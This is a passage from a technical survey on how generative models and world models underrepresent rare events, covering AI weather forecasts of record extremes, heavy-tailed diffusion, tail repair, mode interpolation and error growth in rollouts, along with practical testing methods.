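An average log error can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that rare events get too little probability when their total is correct. If two events are equally rare, and the model makes one 1.9 times as likely as it should be and the other a tenth as likely, their total probability is correct but the average log error is −0.83. Some of the negative error that LeBrun and colleagues measured for rare sentences may come from such uneven errors. The excess probability on damaged strings suggests that rare sentences did lose some probability, but LeBrun and colleagues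 did not measure how much in total.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting allows a test on real data, because decades of records show which events had no local precedent. AI weather models learn from past states of the atmosphere to predict the next one, while conventional models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Earlier tests of AI forecasts on extreme weather often defined extremes by thresholds such as the top 5 per cent of the data, so they mostly covered moderate extremes.

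*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre. The AI models were trained on data from 1979–2017. A record was any value in a test year more extreme than any in those 39 years for the same calendar month and the same cell of a global grid. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them in neighbouring cells during the same event.

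Over all land in 2020, all three AI models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all except Pangu-Weather forecast temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES was better at almost every lead time. The AI models made hot records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's error on temperature records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018, except with Fuxi. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), the published version, keeps the conclusion.

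Scoring a forecast only on days when a record was broken can reward a model that predicts extremes too often, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better than the AI models. The AI models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that a forecast is right.

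### Extrapolation or averaging

These errors could have two causes. A network may fail to extrapolate, so its forecasts tend not to go beyond the most extreme value in its training data. Or it may average over the possible outcomes, because all the AI models in the study give a single forecast and training pulls that forecast towards the middle.

Averaging alone can make forecasts predict too few record temperatures and underestimate extremes by an amount proportional to their distance from normal. Suppose temperature follows a bell curve and today's weather accounts for 90 per cent of the variance two days ahead. The best forecast of the average outcome varies less than the real temperature, and it exceeds a threshold three standard deviations above normal only 58 per cent as often. When the real temperature is at that threshold, the forecast is on average 0.3 standard deviations too low.

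But averaging does not explain why HRES did better. In the same calculation, a perfect physics simulation starting from the same information falls short by the same amount on average on hot days, because its random departures from the average forecast cancel out. The gap between HRES and the AI models was also widest at short lead times, when there is least uncertainty to average over. So Zhang and colleagues are probably right that the AI models extrapolate badly, although the straight-line growth of the errors is weaker evidence for this than they suggest.

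They expected probabilistic AI models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, to have similar trouble. Two papers from October 2026 report otherwise. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds that probabilistic systems outperform even leading physics-based ones for most of the variables and lead times it examines, including for values beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) measures the share of heat records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same day. The share was 39–45 per cent for the European centre's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17 per cent for the AI ensemble WeatherNext2 and 11–21 per cent for another, WeatherGen.

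An ensemble can also capture more records just by being wider, but the AI models did better even on scores that penalize unnecessary width. EMOS is a statistical correction that adjusts the centre and spread of an ensemble's forecasts. With this correction, the physics ensemble missed 9–16 per cent of records, no worse than the AI ensembles. Much of the AI models' advantage over the raw physics ensemble may therefore come from better calibration rather than better modelling of unprecedented weather.

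A local record is also a fairly easy test of extrapolation. A temperature that is unprecedented in one city may be ordinary a thousand kilometres to the south, so a model trained on the whole globe may have seen similar weather. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, attributes such successful predictions to learning from other regions, and Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. An event unlike anything in the global record would be harder to predict.

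In a May 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers behind the HRES comparison said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Given the October results, this is too strong as a general claim about forecasting skill, but it still holds for deterministic models like those the study tested. The release also recommends adding simulated extremes to the training data. There is some evidence that this works, since the model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones better when its training data included strong ones.

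### Why heavy tails are difficult for flows and diffusion models

Some quantities, such as the size of wildfires, have heavy tails, which fall off roughly as a power:

P(X > r) ≈ r^(−γ)

With γ = 2, an outcome ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare. Most generative models start from Gaussian noise, which has a light tail that falls off far faster.

Suppose a flow or a GAN turns noise z into data with a function f that never stretches distances by more than a factor L. Then |f(z)| is at most |f(0)| + L|z|, and so

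P(|f(z)| > r) ≤ P(|z| > (r − |f(0)|)/L)

The right-hand side is a Gaussian tail. Training can make L large, which moves the point where the model's tail becomes too thin, but for any fixed L the tail eventually falls far below a power law. A function that turns a single Gaussian number into a quantity with P(X > r) = 1/r² would have to send 2 to 6.6, 3 to 27, 4 to 178 and 5 to about 1,870. The function would have to keep getting steeper beyond the most extreme training example, where there are no data to train the network to do so.

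Diffusion models have a similar limitation if the learned score changes at a bounded rate, even when the sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The sampler also starts from Gaussian noise, which does not quite match the distribution of fully noised heavy-tailed data. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (Yu and Yu, 2026) points out that adding Gaussian noise to such data does not remove the heavy tail, so the noised data look Gaussian in the middle but not at the extremes.

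Yu and Yu also prove how quickly a diffusion model can approach the true distribution in total variation as the number of examples, n, grows. They use a statistical estimator of the score instead of a neural network. For data with exponential tails, the error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the density is. For power-law tails, their rate is slower and depends on how heavy the tail is. In one dimension with β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples if the tail is exponential and about 14 times as many if the density falls off like 1/x⁴. They have not shown that the slower rate is the best possible. Total variation gives little weight to the tail, so this error mostly reflects common outcomes.

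### Does heavy-tailed noise help?

An obvious remedy is to use noise whose tail is as heavy as the data's. Two diffusion models do this. DLPM uses noise with a power-law tail, and t-EDM uses noise from Student's t-distribution. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) compares them with Gaussian models in theory and in experiments.

In the theory, part of the error comes from starting with the wrong noise and part comes from imperfect training. For a Gaussian model that adds noise without shrinking the data, the starting error falls as 1/√T, where T is the length of the noising process, and the training error does not grow with T. For DLPM, the starting error falls exponentially in T, but the training error grows in proportion to T. A longer DLPM process therefore reduces the starting error but increases the training error, and with limited data the increase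 can cancel the gain.

The two bounds rest on different assumptions, so they don't prove that either model is better. Cherkaoui and colleagues also attribute DLPM's fast start to the way it shrinks the data as it adds noise, not to the noise's heavy tail. Many Gaussian diffusion models also shrink the data and would probably share the advantage.

The experiments used two artificial heavy-tailed distributions in 150 dimensions, rainfall at 150 American cities, and the sizes of wildfires, with at least 20,000 training examples each. The main measure was the tail coverage error, which is computed separately for each level of rarity, such as one in 1,000. The threshold in each dimension is the value that real data exceed that often. The error is the absolute logarithm of the ratio between how often generated data and real data exceed the threshold, averaged over all dimensions. A value of 2.3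 corresponds to generated data exceeding the threshold ten times too often or ten times too rarely.

In one control worth copying, Cherkaoui and colleagues ran DLPM and t-EDM with every network parameter set to zero, so that the samples reflected only the noise and the sampling procedure. On the artificial data, the trained t-EDM had almost the same tail coverage as its zeroed version. A heavy tail in the samples can thus come from the noise alone, without the model having learned anything about the real extremes. On the wildfire data, which is one-dimensional, both heavy-tailed models clearly improved on their zeroed versions. This suggests that their failures in 150 dimensions came at least partly from a shortage of data.

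Gaussian models often matched the heavy-tailed ones and sometimes did better, even at the one-in-10,000 level on the artificial data. Another test used photographs in 100 classes, the largest with ten times as many training images as the smallest. A standard Gaussian diffusion model recovered 56 per cent of the proper share of rare classes, compared with 11 per cent for DLPM and 6 per cent for t-EDM. This test covers rare categories rather than extreme values, and Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each final model only once. Still, it gives little support to the idea that heavy-tailed noise restores rare categories.

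### Repairing the tail after training

In *Radial Tail Repair*, the same researchers (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) propose a correction that doesn't change the trained network. It relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many heavy-tailed distributions, an outcome's distance from the centre becomes independent of its direction and follows a power law once that distance is large enough.

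The method looks for a distance u beyond which this seems to hold for both real and generated samples. It fits a power law to each tail and pushes generated samples outwards until the tails match. If the same share of real and generated samples lies beyond u, a generated sample at distance r moves to

r_new = u · (r/u)^(α_q/α_p)

where α_p and α_q are the exponents of the real and the generated tail. Suppose 5 per cent of both sets lie beyond u = 10, and the real tail then falls as 1/r² and the generated one as 1/r⁴. About 0.3 per cent of generated samples lie beyond 20, and the same share of real ones lies beyond 40. The method therefore moves a generated sample from 20 to 40 without changing its direction.

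On the artificial data, ordinary diffusion models were reasonably accurate for values as rare as about one in 10,000, but increasingly underrepresented the tail beyond that. They had 25,000 training examples, so on average only two or three values in each dimension were that extreme, and the error began roughly where the data became scarce. The repair used 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples and restored much of the missing tail on both the artificial and the rainfall data.

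The repair sometimes overcorrected for the wildfires because the real tail was not exactly a power law. The extrapolation also becomes less certain farther beyond u. With 300 samples beyond u, the paper's minimum, the estimated exponent has a standard error of about 6 per cent. If the true exponent is 2, an error of that size changes the estimated probability at a hundred times u by a factor of about 1.7.

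The correction also does not add combinations of extremes that the model never produces. If a rainfall model never produces storms that hit two particular cities at once, rescaling its storms will not create one. The method does not apply to hazards that are not extreme values of any quantity, such as a child behind a parked car.

Some of the error in a tail is an accident of when training stopped. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, draw samples from 20 checkpoints of a training run instead of one and pool them. The squared error of a tail estimate then contains the term

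b² + σ²/K

where b is the bias that all the checkpoints share, σ² is the variance of their individual errors and K is the number of effectively independent checkpoints. Pooling reduces only σ²/K. For a diffusion model of financial returns, K was about 19, and the share of trials in which the model failed a standard test of how often losses exceed a threshold fell from 54 to 20 per cent. Samples from the true distribution failed in 16 per cent of trials. For one GAN in the study, the errors were so alike that 20 checkpoints were worth only about three. The test concerned the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which is common by the standards of most safety work, and if every checkpoint omits the same hazard, pooling cannot restore it.

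World models also have difficulty when the situation itself is rare, because they have very few examples of what happens next, even if each possible next state is common in that situation. Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Linear Diffusions* with two correlated, normally distributed variables. A standard diffusion model predicted one variable badly when the other took an extreme value. It did much better after they transformed the data so that the distribution to be learned hardly changed from one extreme situation to the next. They used extreme value theory to choose the transformation, but finding one for traffic scenes would be much harder.

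### Training on a model's output

In their experiment, LeBrun and colleagues trained one model on the output of another, which is a common practice. If developers do this repeatedly, rare events can disappear altogether, an effect researchers call model collapse.

A model that only copies frequencies shows why. Suppose an event has a probability of one in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 samples of the previous one. The first set has a 37 per cent chance of lacking the event, as with the warehouse robot's 1,000 recorded stops, and if it does, no later model can recover it. The chance that the event has disappeared is 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten. Its average probability over many such chains of models stays at one in 1,000, so in the few chains where it survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times too common.

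Smooth models lose their tails more gradually. A bell curve fitted to n samples by maximum likelihood has, on average, (n − 1)/n times the true variance. If each round fits a new curve to 100 samples from the previous one, the average variance falls to 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds.

Neural networks do not copy frequencies exactly. The errors that LeBrun and colleagues found suggest that each round would also move probability from rare real sentences to nonsense. Truncated sampling would remove much of the nonsense, but it can also delete a rare real outcome, such as the warehouse robot's collision, in the first round.

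Keeping the original data in every training set helps prevent rare events from disappearing. If 1,000 real records include one collision and developers add 9,000 generated records to them, collisions still make up at least one record in 10,000, at worst a tenth of their original share. An event missing from the original records stays missing unless the added data come from a source with independent information about it, such as a physics simulation of extreme weather.

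### Plotting the error against rarity

A tester can combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose a measure of rarity that does not depend on the model being tested. In an artificial language this can be the true probability. With real data it has to be a proxy, such as the gap between two cars, the margin over a past record or the probability under an independent model. Sorting outcomes by the tested model's own q exaggerates the fault, because the outcomes with the lowest q include many that the model has underestimated.

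2. Divide the outcomes into bins on a logarithmic scale, such as one in 10 to one in 100 and one in 100 to one in 1,000. For each bin, plot the logarithm of the real share divided by the generated share, and keep the sign, which the tail coverage error discards. A curve that rises towards the rare end means a thinned tail. If p(x) and q(x) are both available, plot the average of ln q(x) − ln p(x) as well, since the total for a bin can be right while individual events are badly wrong.

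3. Inspect the generated outcomes in the rare bins and remove the invalid ones before counting. Run a version of the model with an untrained or zeroed network to see how much of the tail comes from the noise alone.

4. For forecasts, examine both the cases in which the extreme event happened and those in which the model predicted it.

5. If the model gives explicit estimates of small probabilities, score them by the factor by which they are wrong. Under squared error, estimating 10⁻⁹ as 10⁻⁸ costs almost nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* provides a score for which an error of a given factor costs nearly the same at any rarity. In one setting of it (α = 2), making an event ten times too rare costs almost five times as much as making it ten times too common, which suits a predictor of hazards.

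6. Estimate how much probability lies outside the data altogether. The Good–Turing formula, which LeBrun and colleagues apply to web text, puts it at the share of observations whose type occurs exactly once. If engineers sort 100,000 recorded drives into types of situation and 200 types occur only once, about 0.2 per cent of future drives will involve a type that the records lack. In the web text, the chance that the next run of three words was new remained substantial even after 10 million samples.

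7. Add error bars and mark where the data end. Ten real examples in a bin leave the ratio uncertain by about a third, so a set of N real examples reaches down to a rarity of roughly 10/N, or about one in 2,500 for 25,000 examples. Draw the curve beyond that point in a different style and state the assumption behind it, such as a power law with a given exponent.

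## Checking for small displacements and blurring

A model can produce every kind of outcome at the right rate and still put things slightly in the wrong place. These errors arise mainly because training on squared error teaches a network to predict averages, and because networks tend to learn gentle curves where the correct function has a sharp step.

### Averages and smoothed steps

If a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere along a 40-centimetre stretch of kerb one second from now, the best single prediction under squared error is the middle. That prediction is wrong by 10 centimetres on average, and nothing in the model's output indicates the error.

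Diffusion models also train on squared error. The network receives a noisy example x_t and predicts the clean one, x₀, so its ideal output is E[x₀ | x_t], the average of the clean examples that could have produced x_t. The score can be computed exactly from this average. Predicting an average is not a problem in itself, because the sampler only takes a small step towards it before making a new prediction at a lower noise level. Problems arise when the network's estimate of the average is smoother than the true average.

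Suppose the data contain only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The ideal prediction from a noisy value x is tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 0.1, it rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as x moves from −0.01 to 0.01. If a network learned a slope one-tenth as steep, it would predict 0.46 at x = 0.05, where the right answer is 0.9999. Few training examples fall near 0.05 at that noise level, so training does little to correct the error. A sample that lands there may end up near 0.46, a value that never occurs in the data.

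### What the convergence theorems promise

Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved how much damage an imperfect score can do to a diffusion model's samples. Their main assumptions are that:

- the true score changes at a bounded rate at every noise level, by at most L times the distance moved;
- the data have a finite mean squared size, m²;
- the learned score has a mean squared error of at most ε² at every noise level the sampler uses.

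Up to a constant factor, the total variation between the true distribution and the model's is then at most

√KL(p‖γ) · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh)·√T + ε√T

Here γ is the standard Gaussian, T the length of the noising process, d the number of dimensions and h the step size. The first term arises because the sampler starts from pure noise instead of fully noised data, and it shrinks quickly as T grows. Smaller steps reduce the second term. The third is the network's error, which is 0.03 times the unknown constant when T = 9 and ε = 0.01.

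Unlike many earlier results, the theorem does not require the data to form a single cluster. But it cannot apply directly to data that lie on a thin surface, as images probably do, because the sampler's output spreads over the whole space. The total variation distance between the output and the data is then 1, however accurate the score is. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the sampler slightly early and compare its output with a slightly noised version of the data. If the data values are bounded, the output is close to this noised version in total variation, and the noised version is close to the real data in Wasserstein distance. Such a guarantee still allows every sample to be slightly out of place and a small share of samples to be anything at all.

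Jain and Zhang (2025), in *A Sharp KL-Convergence Analysis for Diffusion Models under Minimal Assumptions*, drop the assumption that the score changes at a bounded rate. Their sampler alternates a deterministic step with a smaller step that adds noise. If p_δ is the data with noise of variance δ and K is the number of steps, their bound is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

KL(p_δ‖q) ≤ (d + m²)·e^(−T) + d²/K² + T·ε²

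Reaching a KL of ε² takes about d/ε steps, compared with d/ε² in the previous best result. The number of steps also grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, whereas in Chen and colleagues' result for bounded data, halving the permitted displacement multiplies the number of steps by 256.

The number of dimensions can be very large for images, and other papers replace it with something smaller. *Low-dimensional adaptation of diffusion models* (2025) bounds the discretisation error in terms of the data's intrinsic dimension, k, and *Dimension-Free Convergence of Diffusion Models for Approximate Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) removes the dimension for data close to a mixture of bell curves. These improvements mostly concern how many steps the sampler needs. The score error still enters the bounds roughly in proportion to ε, and the theorems do not show that a trained network makes ε small.

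Wu and Cai bound the score error, but only for an estimator they constructed. With n examples and a small noise variance t, the squared error is at most about 1/(n·t^(k/2+1)) for k ≥ 2. For k = 4, dividing t by 10 multiplies this bound by 1,000. The score is therefore hardest to learn at the lowest noise levels, which determine exact positions. Stopping early avoids these levels but leaves a slight blur.

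### What an average error leaves open

The ε² in these theorems is the learned score's squared error, averaged over noised real examples. If the squared error is 100 in a region that contains one in 10,000 of these examples, the region adds only 0.01 to the average. Chen and colleagues say nobody should expect the learned score to be accurate where the true density is very low, since training includes few or no examples there.

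The average also does not limit how rare the model can make a hazard. Liu, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, give what they believe is the first bound on a diffusion model's Rényi divergence, which at orders above 1 penalizes large ratios p/q heavily. In their bound the score error appears as

1/(α − 1) · ln E[exp(8(2α − 1)(4α − 1)·T·e²)]

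where e² is the squared score error averaged along one path of the exact reverse process. At order α = 2, the factor before T·e² is 168. Suppose the score is perfect on all paths except one in 10,000, where e² is 0.1, and T is 5. The term T·ε² in the KL bound is then 0.00005, but the term in the Rényi bound is about 75. Both are upper limits, so the real divergence may be far smaller. But a low training loss controls only the ordinary average, and a developer cannot infer from it that the exponential one is small. The bound also assumes that the data's tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, which excludes quantities such as wildfire sizes.

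### A robot that must keep 10 centimetres away

Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person, and its world model misplaces objects by only 1 centimetre on average.

If the robot plans movements that bring it exactly 10 centimetres from a person in the model, the average error gives no useful limit on how often the robot breaks the rule. It breaks the rule on half of these approaches if errors are equally likely in either direction, and on all of them if the model always places people 1 centimetre too far away.

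Suppose the robot keeps 10 + m centimetres away in the model. It can break the rule only if the model has misplaced something by more than m centimetres. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. Here the average error is 1 centimetre, so the failure rate is at most 1/m. Knowing more about the errors can give a tighter limit. A bell curve with the same average error has a standard deviation of 1.25 centimetres. If we know only this root-mean-square error, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of 1.57/m². If we also know that the errors follow the bell curve, we can compute the rate directly.

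| Margin | Limit from the average error | Limit from the root-mean-square error | Rate if errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | none | none | 50% |
| 2 cm | 50% | 39% | 5.5% |
| 3 cm | 33% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 5 cm | 20% | 6.3% | 0.003% |
| 10 cm | 10% | 1.6% | practically zero |

A model that is exact four times in five and wrong by slightly more than 5 centimetres the rest of the time would nearly reach the limit of 20 per cent at 5 centimetres, even though that limit seems very pessimistic. The average error alone therefore doesn't justify the figures in the bell-curve column. A model that is usually exact but places the person a metre too far away one time in a hundred also has an average error of 1 centimetre, and its failure rate is about 1 per cent at every margin in the table.

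The average must also come from the situations in which the rule matters. If a person is within reach in only 1 per cent of the test data, the average in those cases could be a metre even when the overall average is 1 centimetre. For a world model, the engineer has to compare prediction and outcome in the same situation. A small Wasserstein distance over all situations isn't enough, because a model could predict the right set of distances but at the wrong moments.

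Under the two-part guarantee of Chen and colleagues, the guaranteed failure rate is the rate from the margin plus the total variation. If the total variation is 0.01, no margin brings the guaranteed failure rate below 1 per cent. All of this applies to a single prediction, but the displacement can grow over a rollout.

### Outcomes between the modes

Shifting an outcome by 1 centimetre within a cluster of real outcomes usually produces another plausible outcome. A smooth error that puts an outcome between two clusters can produce something that doesn't exist. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes this in diffusion models and calls it mode interpolation.

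Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million samples from the model, some fell in the gaps between the curves, where the true distribution has almost no probability and the training data had no examples. These samples became rarer with more training data and more sampling steps. Moving the third curve from 3 to 4 also reduced the number between the second and third curves. On a grid of 25 clusters, the model produced such samples only between nearest neighbours. None appeared when the researchers ran the sampler with the true score in place of the network's, so the network's smoothing of the score was responsible.

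In another experiment, each training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and each shape appeared with probability one half. About 5 per cent of the model's images had two shapes of the same kind. Interpolation in pixels cannot explain this, because averaging two images would produce two faint shapes. Aithal and colleagues found that the invalid images lay between two groups of valid images in the network's internal representation. A tester who measures only displacement in pixels could therefore miss how the invalid images relate to the valid ones.

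They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. They present this as mode interpolation in real data, which may be right, but the experiment shows only that the model sometimes gets the number of fingers wrong. Nobody can repeat the decisive check on photographs, because it requires the true score, which is unknown for them.

Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues (2026), in *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data*, applied an exact check to a more complicated case. They used an artificial language with 16 tokens and sequences of eight, in which only 16,384 of about 4 billion possible sequences obey the rules. They gave each token a position in a plane, which made each sequence a point in continuous space, and trained a diffusion model on half of the valid sequences. Because the set of valid sequences is finite,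 they could also compute the ideal prediction E[x₀ | x_t]. All the sequences generated with ideal predictions were valid, compared with 79 per cent of those generated with the trained network.

Invalid sequences have a true probability of zero, so the total variation in this experiment was at least 0.21. The convergence theorems allow such a value when the average score error is large enough. Paths that ended in valid sequences and those that ended in invalid ones looked the same for the first half of sampling. They separated when 40 to 50 per cent of the noising time was left, about where one broad cloud of probability begins to split into many clusters. Some paths then entered the gaps between clusters, where the network had hardly any training examples, and it failed to bring them back.

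Restarting from that stage with fresh noise often corrected a bad path. With enough attempts from a given starting point, at least one nearly always gave a valid sequence. At 5 per cent of the noising time, restarting no longer helped, because the sequence was almost complete.

Shabalin and colleagues also tested two remedies that need less computation. One keeps the predicted clean sequence at each step, discards the current noisy version and adds new noise. The other gives the network its own previous prediction as an extra input. Together they raised one short-story model's score on Mauve, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles real text, from 16 to 82, but lowered its diversity score from 34 to 23. Trading diversity for realism in this way suits a model that chooses actions better than one that predicts hazards.

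The two remedies did not help with images, and Shabalin and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to discrete data. That conclusion seems too broad, because continuous data can also contain discrete facts, such as the number of fingers on a hand or the side on which a car passes an obstacle. The duplicated shapes that Aithal and colleagues reported were errors in such a fact.

### Samples that crowd together

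A diffusion model can also make the opposite error and put its samples too close to one another. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, found this in models of small photographs and faces. The individual images looked good, but some were unusually similar to their nearest neighbours, with the same background colour or the face turned the same way. Samplers that add fresh noise at each step had much less of this error, even with the same network. Unlike mode dropping, this error can occur within a cluster while every cluster is still present.

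They trace the error to the highest noise levels, where the network's task is almost trivial because the input is nearly pure noise and the network only has to return it. Yet wider networks did worse there, although they did better at low noise. The error did not appear in a network trained only on high noise, so learning the difficult low-noise task seems to interfere with learning the easy one.

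A deterministic sampler then preserves the error. If the network pushes samples slightly towards some points at the start, it tends to push them the same way at later steps, and nothing spreads them out again. An invented one-dimensional example shows how strong the effect can be. Let the error in the sampler's velocity be

v(x) = −0.01·sin(2πx/0.02)

and let it act for one unit of time. No sample moves by more than 0.01. But samples converge on a point every 0.02 units, and the density there rises by a factor of e^π, or 23. Halfway between these points it falls by the same factor. The Wasserstein distance is below 0.01, while the ratio p/q ranges from about 1/23 to 23.

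The velocity error in the example is small but its slope is not, which also makes it plausible that proofs about deterministic samplers need stronger assumptions. Jain and Zhang note that a small average score error does not guarantee a small total variation distance for these samplers, and that existing proofs also assume a limit on the error in how the score changes from point to point.

Adding a noisy correction at each step, training separate networks for high and low noise, and giving the network a direct path from input to output each reduced the crowding. Zhang and colleagues offer these changes as support for their explanation, not as complete cures. Random steps do not prevent invalid outcomes, since the sampler that produced the invalid sequences in the artificial language was random.

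### Tests

**Distance to the nearest valid outcome.** When the true clusters are known, a tester can count the samples that lie far from all of them. Aithal and colleagues set the limit at six standard deviations. With real data, the tester can measure the distance from each generated sample to the nearest example in a reference set, and do the same for held-out real examples. If 6 per cent of the generated samples but only 1 per cent of the held-out examples are more than 8 centimetres away, roughly 5 per cent of the generated samples need inspection. Distances that are too small can mean the model copies its training data. A distance between pixels could miss an extra finger, because the finger changes few pixels.

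**Rates of rule violation.** A program can check that no two solid objects overlap, that a generated sequence obeys its grammar or that a hand has five fingers. It should first run on real data, because sensor errors there may break the same rules. If an artificial version of the task has exact predictions, comparing them with the trained network's predictions shows whether the network or the sampler causes the violations, as in the experiment of Shabalin and colleagues.

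A tester can catch some invalid samples without a rule. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the predicted clean image changed during part of the sampling process, because the prediction tended to keep changing for samples between modes. On the images of shapes, a cut-off on this variance removed 95 per cent of the invalid images and kept 95 per cent of the valid ones. If 5 per cent of the images were invalid before filtering, about 0.3 per cent would be invalid afterwards. On the images of hands, the cut-off removed 80 per cent of the invalid images and kept 81 per cent of the valid ones. Discarding a fifth of the valid samples may change the rates of rare events, so a tester should measure those rates again after filtering.

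**Comparison at several scales.** Zhang and colleagues count how many neighbours each sample has within a distance r, then compare the tail of these counts with that of the training data at several values of r. A simpler version is the ratio

R(r) = (share of generated pairs closer than r) / (share of real pairs closer than r)

Crowding raises R above 1 at small distances but leaves it near 1 at large ones. Blurring lowers R below 1 at small distances. For example, if a two-dimensional bell-shaped cluster is 25 per cent too wide in each dimension, R falls to 1/1.25², or 0.64. Checking a single distance r is not enough, because the two errors can cancel at a particular distance. Running the same network with a random and a deterministic sampler helps to show which sampler causes the crowding.

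R stays at 1 if the model moves everything by the same amount, since the distances between samples do not change. To find such a shift, the tester has to compare predictions with real outcomes in the same situations and record how far off each prediction is. For the robot arm, these records can also replace the assumption of a bell curve. If no error exceeds 5 centimetres in 3,000 independent approaches to a person, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches of that kind.

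## How one-step errors grow in a world model's rollouts

The margins worked out for the robot arm apply to a single prediction. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an error at one step can affect every later prediction. Theorems bound how fast these errors can grow, and experiments from 2026 show where trained models make them.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose a robot follows a fixed policy and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Its value in a state s is the expected sum of its future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. Since each reward is at most 1, the value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

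Let V_p(s) be the value in reality and V_q(s) the value in the model, and suppose that the model's one-step predictions are within a total variation of ε of the truth in every state. The reward in s is the same in both, so the two values differ only through the next state s′:

V_p(s) − V_q(s) = γ·Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))·V_q(s′) + γ·Σ p(s′)·(V_p(s′) − V_q(s′))

The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. V_q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so putting a share ε of the probability in the wrong place changes its average by at most ε/(1 − γ). The second sum is the average error from the next state onwards, which is at most D, the largest error in any state. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the simulation lemma:

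D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the predicted value can be wrong by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. The bound has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the model can err at every step, and another because a single error can affect all the rewards that follow.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma is somewhat too pessimistic, because it lets the same probability go astray more than once. The exact worst case is

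1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This is 9.0 for the same figures. The difference is larger for worse models. At ε = 0.02, the lemma allows an error of 198, which is impossible, while the exact limit is 66. The example that reaches the exact limit is a machine that never breaks down in reality but, in the model, breaks down permanently with probability ε at each step. At ε = 0.001, the machine in the model has a 90 per cent chance of still working after 100 steps, but only a 37 per cent chance after 1,000.

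The error need not be small in every state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's real path, and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a similar limit for the path in the model. In both, ε becomes an average over the states the policy visits, which may differ greatly from the average over the training data. Suppose a model is perfect except in one situation, where it is always wrong. If that situation makes up one step in 10,000 of the recorded data, the measured ε is 0.0001 and the lemma appears to limit the error to about 1. For a new policy that is in that situation on one step in 100, the limit is 99.

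### KL adds up and density ratios multiply

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, point out. The logarithm of p/q for a whole rollout is therefore the sum of the logarithms for its steps. (The policy is the same in the model as in reality, so its own probabilities cancel.) Averaging over real rollouts gives

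KL(rollout) = Σ E[KL(p(·|s_t, a_t) ‖ q(·|s_t, a_t))]

where the sum runs over the steps t and the average over the states and actions that really occur. If each step contributes 0.000002, then 100 steps contribute 0.0002. Because 2·TV² is at most the KL, the total variation between whole rollouts is then at most 0.01. Adding up one-step total variations of 0.001 would only limit it to 0.1. But a model that rules out a real outcome at any step the robot may reach has an infinite KL for the whole rollout.

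The one-step density ratios multiply over a particular sequence of events. If a collision requires ten unlikely moves in a row, and the model gives each move half its true probability, the model makes the collision 1,024 times too rare. A tester who checked each of those moves separately would find no ratio above 2.

### How dynamics amplify small displacements

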